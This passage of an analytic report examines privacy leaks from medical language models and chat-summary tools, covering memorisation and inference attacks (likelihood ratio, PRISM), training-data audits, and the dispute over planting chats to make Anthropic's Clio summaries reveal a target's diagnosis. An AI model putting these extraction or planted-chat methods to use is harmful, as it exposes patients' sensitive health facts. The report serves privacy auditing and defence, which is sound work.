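| Correctly flagged (60%) | 3,000 | 60 |
| People without it | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged (2%) | 100 | 198 |
| Precision | 97% | 23% |

The abortion result is close to this example, since the model exposed 57% of the patients who had had an abortion and wrongly labelled 1 of the other 99. In the training data, 7.7% of patients had an abortion in their notes, and at that rate the same performance would give a precision of about 83%. For HIV the share was 0.9%, and precision depends on a false alarm rate that the test is too small to measure. The model made no false alarms among 109 patients without HIV, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Precision would be about 9% at a 3% false alarm rate and 100% at zero. We therefore can't tell from this test whether someone who ran the model on a whole practice would be nearly always right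 or nearly always wrong when it flagged HIV.

For someone with a single target, the base rate is how likely they thought the fact was beforehand. The first column of the illustration fits a former partner who thinks there is an even chance that a woman had an abortion, while the second is closer to the situation of a stranger working through a list of names.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested patients among whom diagnoses occurred at realistic rates. Their model, EHRMamba2, was trained on coded hospital records (lists of diagnoses, tests and medicines) rather than written notes. They removed the sensitive diagnosis and its related codes from the start of a patient's record, had the model continue the record many times, and counted the diagnosis as predicted if it appeared in more than 30% of the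 continuations.

| Type of diagnosis | Share of patients with it | Precision, first 50 codes known | Share of those patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 41% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 58% | 8% |
| Mental health | 6% | 72% | 11% |

When the model had only demographic information, it made no predictions. With 50 codes from a patient's medical record, its precision was far above the base rate, but it found few of the patients with the diagnosis. An attacker who has that many codes already knows a great deal about the person.

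This comparison included no patients from outside the training data, so it can't separate memory from inference. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead changed the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change made the prediction disappear, they would suspect that the model had memorised that patient. For a patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse, the prediction held at similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. The check is weak, though, because a model might recognise a patient from the other codes whatever the age. It is also hard to tell memory from inference by reading the record. They flagged a 48-year-old whose record listed a history of falls and little else, and for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They saw no relevant clue in the record, but heavy drinkers fall more often, so a doctor might have had the same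 suspicion.

### From one condition to another

Rosenblatt and colleagues developed an attack that uses a few of a person's known conditions to look for others. They tested it on language models they had trained to summarise doctor-patient conversations, using 948 examples. The attacker lists the known medical terms, such as diabetes and hypertension, and reads off the probability the model assigns to one more term.

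A high probability alone does not show that a model has leaked a patient's information. In one example, Jane Doe has osteoarthritis. People with osteoarthritis may be more likely to smoke, so a model could give "smoker" a high probability without being trained on her record.

Their first method, the likelihood ratio attack, puts the same question to a second model, trained on similar notes that do not include hers. The score is

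ratio = *p*(target) / *p*(shadow)

- *p*(target) is the probability that the model under attack gives to the new term.
- *p*(shadow) is the probability that the second model gives to it.

If the target model and the shadow model both give "smoker" a probability of 6%, the ratio is 1 and the attacker has learned nothing about Jane in particular. If the target model gives 6% and the shadow model 2%, the ratio is 3, and one explanation is that the target model was trained on her record.

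The shadow model may have missed a link that exists in the wider population, in which case the ratio would be high for everyone with osteoarthritis. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore designed PRISM, which adds a "world" probability, the average from three general models that trained on neither set of notes. They treat it as a mixture of what a model would predict if it had seen her record and what it would predict if it had not. Solving for the first part gives

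score = [*p*(world) − (1 − *m*) × *p*(shadow)] / *m*

Here *m* is the estimated chance that her record was in the training data, and it rises with the ratio. If the attacker starts from an even chance, *m* = ratio² / (ratio² + 1), so a ratio of 3 gives *m* = 0.9.

Under this formula, PRISM's score for "smoker" rises the more strongly general models connect osteoarthritis with smoking, which is not what the smoker example calls for. With a ratio of 3 and a shadow probability of 2%, raising the world probability from 1% to 5% raises the score from 0.9% to 5.3%. The score can filter out terms that are implausible for such a patient, but it is also higher for good guesses, so PRISM's successes are a mixture of leaks and inference.

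The researchers tested 4,302 terms from the notes, 1,034 of them distinct. The table gives the share of true terms that each method caught when it wrongly accepted 2% of the false ones. Random guessing would catch 2%. The researchers used a classifier trained on labelled examples as their reference point.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
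| Classifier | 6.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 0.68–0.73 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 0.59–0.67 |
| PRISM | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 0.63–0.67 |

The best of these results, 9.5% of true terms caught at a 2% false alarm rate, would give a precision of about 83% if half of the candidate terms were true and about 5% if 1% were. In Llama, the likelihood ratio caught 17.5% of the terms that occurred only once in the training notes and 2.5% of those that occurred more than once. PRISM caught 5.6% of the terms that occurred more than once.

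It is doubtful how much these results reflect the individual patient. The false terms came from notes outside the training data, so a model could favour a true term because the term appeared somewhere in its training data. In one experiment the researchers replaced three quarters of the known terms with wrong ones, and PRISM's area fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. An attack that works almost as well when most of the facts about the patient are wrong can't be relying much on those facts, though the researchers describe the result as robustness to an attacker's mistakes.

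Some of the successful examples also look like ordinary medical inference. In one, the attacker knows that the patient takes Coumadin and Cardizem and has chest pain, and infers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe both drugs. In another, the attacker infers epilepsy from seizures. The inference from migraines, arthritis and an anxiety disorder to an underactive thyroid is harder to explain that way.

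A test with differential privacy supports the same conclusion. When a smaller Llama model was trained with ε = 3, the likelihood ratio attack's area under the curve fell to 0.51, about chance, while the classifier still scored 0.64. Differential privacy leaves general patterns alone, so the classifier's remaining score probably comes mostly from them.

### Why some models memorise more than others

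Identifiers that a model reproduces are better evidence of memorization than diagnoses, because few identifiers can be guessed. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals, and it reproduced 3,192 identifying details from them. Of the 200 outputs they read, 98 contained other potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses and family relationships. They also compared a medical model, Me-LLaMA, with a model from the Llama 2 family it was built on. Given the first 50 tokens of a hospital note, Me-LLaMA reproduced a passage of 30 tokens about 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the Llama 2 model.

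These tests make the strong assumption that the attacker already has the beginning of the record. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out that large data breaches are often a simpler way to get patients' information than attacking a model.

A newer test, reported in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found almost no leak. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients. They picked 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it, gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other training record, and had it continue each one 20 times. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. For patients without depression, the figures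 were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model mentioned depression more often for patients who had it, so its guesses were slightly better than chance, but the test detected no leak from the training data. Because 12% of patients in the database had depression, a continuation that mentioned it would be right only about 17% of the time.

The prompts were short, and depression often appears much later in a record, so the model could have memorised more than this test revealed. Stibbe and colleagues therefore trained a second copy with a random label, A or B, at the end of each record. As with the random keys in the chat test, medical knowledge could not help the model predict the labels. It recovered them with an area of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for patients outside the training data. A version deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000 and 0.500, which confirms that the test can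 detect strong memorisation.

Ronaghi and colleagues' result may differ for several reasons. Their model was about 180 times larger, it read free text with names and dates, and its training continued past the point where it predicted new patients best. Doctors also copy text from one note into the next, so the model may have seen the same sensitive sentence many times. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Rosenblatt and colleagues did find, however, that their attacks worked better on larger models and on models that had seen the notes ten or more times instead of once.

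Some developers now run a check of this kind before release. *Osler* (2026) describes medical models that took about a third of their training data from a public hospital database. The developers measured how well a test could identify records the models had trained on, then subtracted the test's score on the same models before medical training. The difference in area under the curve was 0.047 for the larger model and 0.025 for the smaller one. Both were below the limit of 0.05 that the developers had set in advance, though the larger model was close to it.

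## Audits and evidence from systems in use

The experiments on chat summaries and patient records used systems that researchers had built or trained for the purpose. The risk in systems that the public uses depends first on how much users tell them about their health.

### Health details in real chats

Estimates of the share of chats that involve health range from about 4% to 21%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label the topics of 5,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from people who got free use of a chatbot and agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) covers all ChatGPT messages, and Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers a year of ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*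 (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) covers only health conversations with Microsoft's assistant.

| Source | Chats | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 from WildChat | healthcare as a topic | 4.1% |
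| OpenAI | all ChatGPT messages | about healthcare | over 5% |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations | mainly about health | about 10% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 ChatGPT conversations | any personal health information | about 21% |
| Zaman and Hoque | the same | mainly a stigmatised condition, such as HIV or addiction | about 1.7% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | over 500,000 Copilot health conversations | a particular person's symptoms or condition | about 19% |

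The 21% is the only figure for all chats that is meant to count personal disclosures, and it includes many mild ones. In about 40% of those conversations, the main disclosure was an age, sex or job given as background to a health or fitness question. These details aren't very private, but a baseline guesser starts from them. The 4.1% includes questions that reveal no diagnosis, such as one about the legal age for taking steroids in Estonia.

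Mireshghallah and colleagues also report that software found personal details in over 70% of WildChat queries. Most of these were names of people and organisations, and many may belong to characters in stories users asked the chatbot to write. WildChat is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) says it leans towards casual and creative chats, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate it.

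ChatGPT also keeps notes about its users, called memories, after a chat ends. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 of them. For over 95%, a search for phrases like "remember this" found no request to remember anything in the user's preceding message. A model classed 41% of the memories as containing health information, but it also rated 82% of all memories as no privacy risk. More than half of the health memories must therefore have been rated as no risk, which suggests they revealed little.

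Zaman and Hoque argue that an assistant's memory turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Their examples fit this claim, but their counts don't show that memory keeps sensitive material more often than other material. Symptoms made up 4% of the health disclosures in memory and 16% of those in chats, while stigmatised conditions made up 5% in memory and 8% in chats. A saved note still carries more risk than an old chat, because the assistant may use it in a later reply, as assistants did in Huang and colleagues' test.

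### Anthropic's check in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues introduced Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising chats, and measured how much private information remained after each step. A model rated each text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody), and ratings of 1 and 2 counted as private. They found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw chats, about 1.5% of the short descriptions of those chats, and none of the group summaries. Their 10% baseline is the rate of private information in the raw chats and does not measure guessing.

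They tested the rater on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% of them correctly. They had made the unsafe half by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into safe summaries. The test therefore shows that the rater can spot a name, but not that it can spot a summary that reveals an unnamed person's illness to someone who knows her age and symptoms. A similar rater, Clio's final safeguard, passed every summary that gave away a disease in Annamalai and colleagues' attack, so the 2024 check would probably have missed a leak like that too. Such leaks are much less likely when nobody is attacking the system.

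### The outside audit in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published group summaries from three outside studies of about 250,000 chats each. Before the release, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the summaries. According to Anthropic, the testers got the summaries, a description of the risks to look for, two weeks, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

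The description of risks, or threat model, assumes an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes. This person knows how the tool works, which questions the researchers asked and how many chats they sampled. The outsider can also use the best AI models and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including social media and public records. (Anthropic updated the document after the audit, so the testers worked from a slightly different version.) An attack succeeds if it does any of these things:

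- links an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness
- reveals something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- connects an identifiable organisation to something it has not made public.

Narrowing a summary down to a few real people can also count, and the more sensitive the topic, the larger that set can be.

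The testers could not identify any user and found no violation of the threat model. However, they linked one summary to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because summaries can repeat distinctive wording from a tool that many people use. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm, since the link doesn't identify a particular person. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially and to run the testers' method on future releases.

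This is better evidence than the 2024 check because skilled outsiders attacked real data. But nobody gave them a list of people whose chats were in the sample, so they had no known targets to find or miss. Anthropic's account also doesn't give the number of attempts. Without it, readers can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the data are safe or would just take more than two weeks to crack.

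### The dispute over planted chats

Annamalai and colleagues say that the audit does not rule out their attack, in which an outsider adds chats to the pool. They argue that sharing results with outside researchers gives those researchers, and people they know, a motive and an opportunity to plant chats. They also argue that Anthropic did not consider this.

The criticism is partly unfair, because the threat model discusses planted chats and dismisses them as impractical. It also discusses malicious researchers, and relies on Anthropic's review of each study's design to stop them. But it does not consider a researcher who also plants chats. One of Anthropic's main reasons for calling planted chats impractical is that an attacker would not know what question researchers were studying, or when, but a member of the research team who helped write the question would know it.

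Annamalai and colleagues add that the remaining protection is the difficulty of inserting perhaps millions of chats. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this.

Random sampling also protects people in a way that planting chats can't overcome. Suppose a study samples one chat in 1,000 and drops groups of fewer than 50. An attacker could get 50 planted chats into the sample by submitting about 50,000, but the target's chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. If she had discussed her illness in 20 chats, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be about 2%. In Annamalai and colleagues' experiments, the target's chat was always in the pool, so their success rates apply only to people whose chats a study has picked.

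When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and described fixes it was exploring, including restricting access to the tool and better filtering of sensitive content in both the chat descriptions and the group summaries. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these fixes will be enough without a formal guarantee, because filters miss things and attackers can disguise their attacks.

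Desfontaines wrote before the August release. He had not criticised Clio when it came out, because its layers of protection sounded reasonable and nobody had shown a real-world risk. He also points out that the attack ran in laboratory conditions, with no live system and no real users' data. But he wants privacy tools to meet the standard of cryptography, where experts don't take a new protocol seriously unless its designers state what an attacker can do and analyse the consequences. The August threat model states what an attacker can do, but its analysis of planted chats is still a judgment about how much trouble an attacker would take.

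The same dispute could arise over Microsoft's and OpenAI's usage reports, since both companies also use language models to process the underlying chats. Annamalai and colleagues argue that both systems are vulnerable to planted chats. They think OpenAI's is less vulnerable because it sorts chats into fixed categories instead of describing them freely. OpenAI also publishes only totals covering at least 100 users, but Annamalai and colleagues point out that an attacker could use planted chats to reach that number. They have not tested the attack on either system.

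### Finding a person and learning her diagnosis

An identification test measures whether someone can trace released data to a person, while an inference test measures whether someone can work out a known person's illness. A system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a summary mentions a 67-year-old retired bus driver with a tremor who asked about medicine for Parkinson's disease. A stranger could not identify her from this, but a neighbour who has noticed the tremor would learn the diagnosis.

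The 2026 audit nominally covered inferred illnesses, which Anthropic's threat model lists among the harms, but the testers could not have checked an inferred diagnosis because they had no medical facts about anyone in the data. The outsider in the threat model also has only public information, which excludes what a neighbour has seen.

Neither audit reported how often guesses would be right without a leak. This omission matters a lot for diagnoses, but less for identification, because hardly anyone names a stranger correctly by luck. If a tester with the 47-disease list had claimed a diagnosis for each of Annamalai and colleagues' 100 invented patients, about 22 would have been right with no leak. An audit could measure inference by recruiting volunteers, giving each a randomly drawn, made-up fact to mention in a chat, and including those chats in the sample. If the testers then recovered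 none of 300 such facts, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a less statistical test called the "motivated intruder" test. As Anthropic summarises it, the intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone in the released data and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic based its outsider on this intruder and added access to the best AI models.

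A test like this needs no disease rates or simulated patients, so an evaluator can run it on real data. The result depends on who plays the intruder and for how long, and a dataset that passes this year may fail when models improve. The test is suited to checking whether people are identifiable, but it is a poor measure of guessed diagnoses because an intruder can guess correctly by luck.

### The interview transcripts

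An outsider did identify some participants in a different Anthropic release. In December 2025 the company published 1,250 anonymised interviews that Claude had conducted with people about their views on AI. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* reports that Tianshi Li, a computer scientist there, started with the 125 interviews with scientists and kept the 24 that mentioned specific studies. Using a widely available language model, she linked six of them (25%) to a particular paper, and in some cases to the individual scientist. She had her first results within a day.

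The six matched interviews are 25% of the 24 she examined, about 5% of the scientists' interviews and 0.5% of the whole release. Six out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 45%. A correct match could not plausibly be luck, because there are millions of papers to choose from. The article does not report whether the scientists confirmed the matches.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their answers published and that it had not attributed any answer to a named person. Li argues that people reveal themselves gradually in an interview and may not realise how much they have said.

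Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their papers describe the same work in public. Most patients have no such record unless they have posted about their illness online. Anthropic also released these interviews as full transcripts, while the Imperial testers had only group summaries, so Li's success doesn't contradict their failure. Li's result is still a warning to anyone who plans to publish interviews with patients, because an intruder who can put a name to a transcript doesn't have to guess an illness the patient has stated.

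### Guesses about real people

People use chatbots to work out what is wrong with someone else. OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso of San Francisco, whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost her vision. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and got a warning about dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and her mother went to hospital. OpenAI picked this case to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often such guesses are right, but a snoop would use a chatbot in the same way.

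In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' data, about one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. That would be roughly 14,000 conversations. Nearly all of these users were probably trying to help.

None of the audits and usage studies described here documents a malicious case, but none of them looked for one. Even a thorough search that found no reports would be weak evidence that such guessing is rare, because it could show only that the guesses had not led to public complaints or court cases. The victim seldom learns of the guess, and a correct guess looks like ordinary gossip. The chat itself may look like a carer's question or a question about the user, since a snoop can type "I'm 30 and my neck is stiff" about a colleague. Planted chats would at least leave traces in a company's logs, where its staff could search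 for them.
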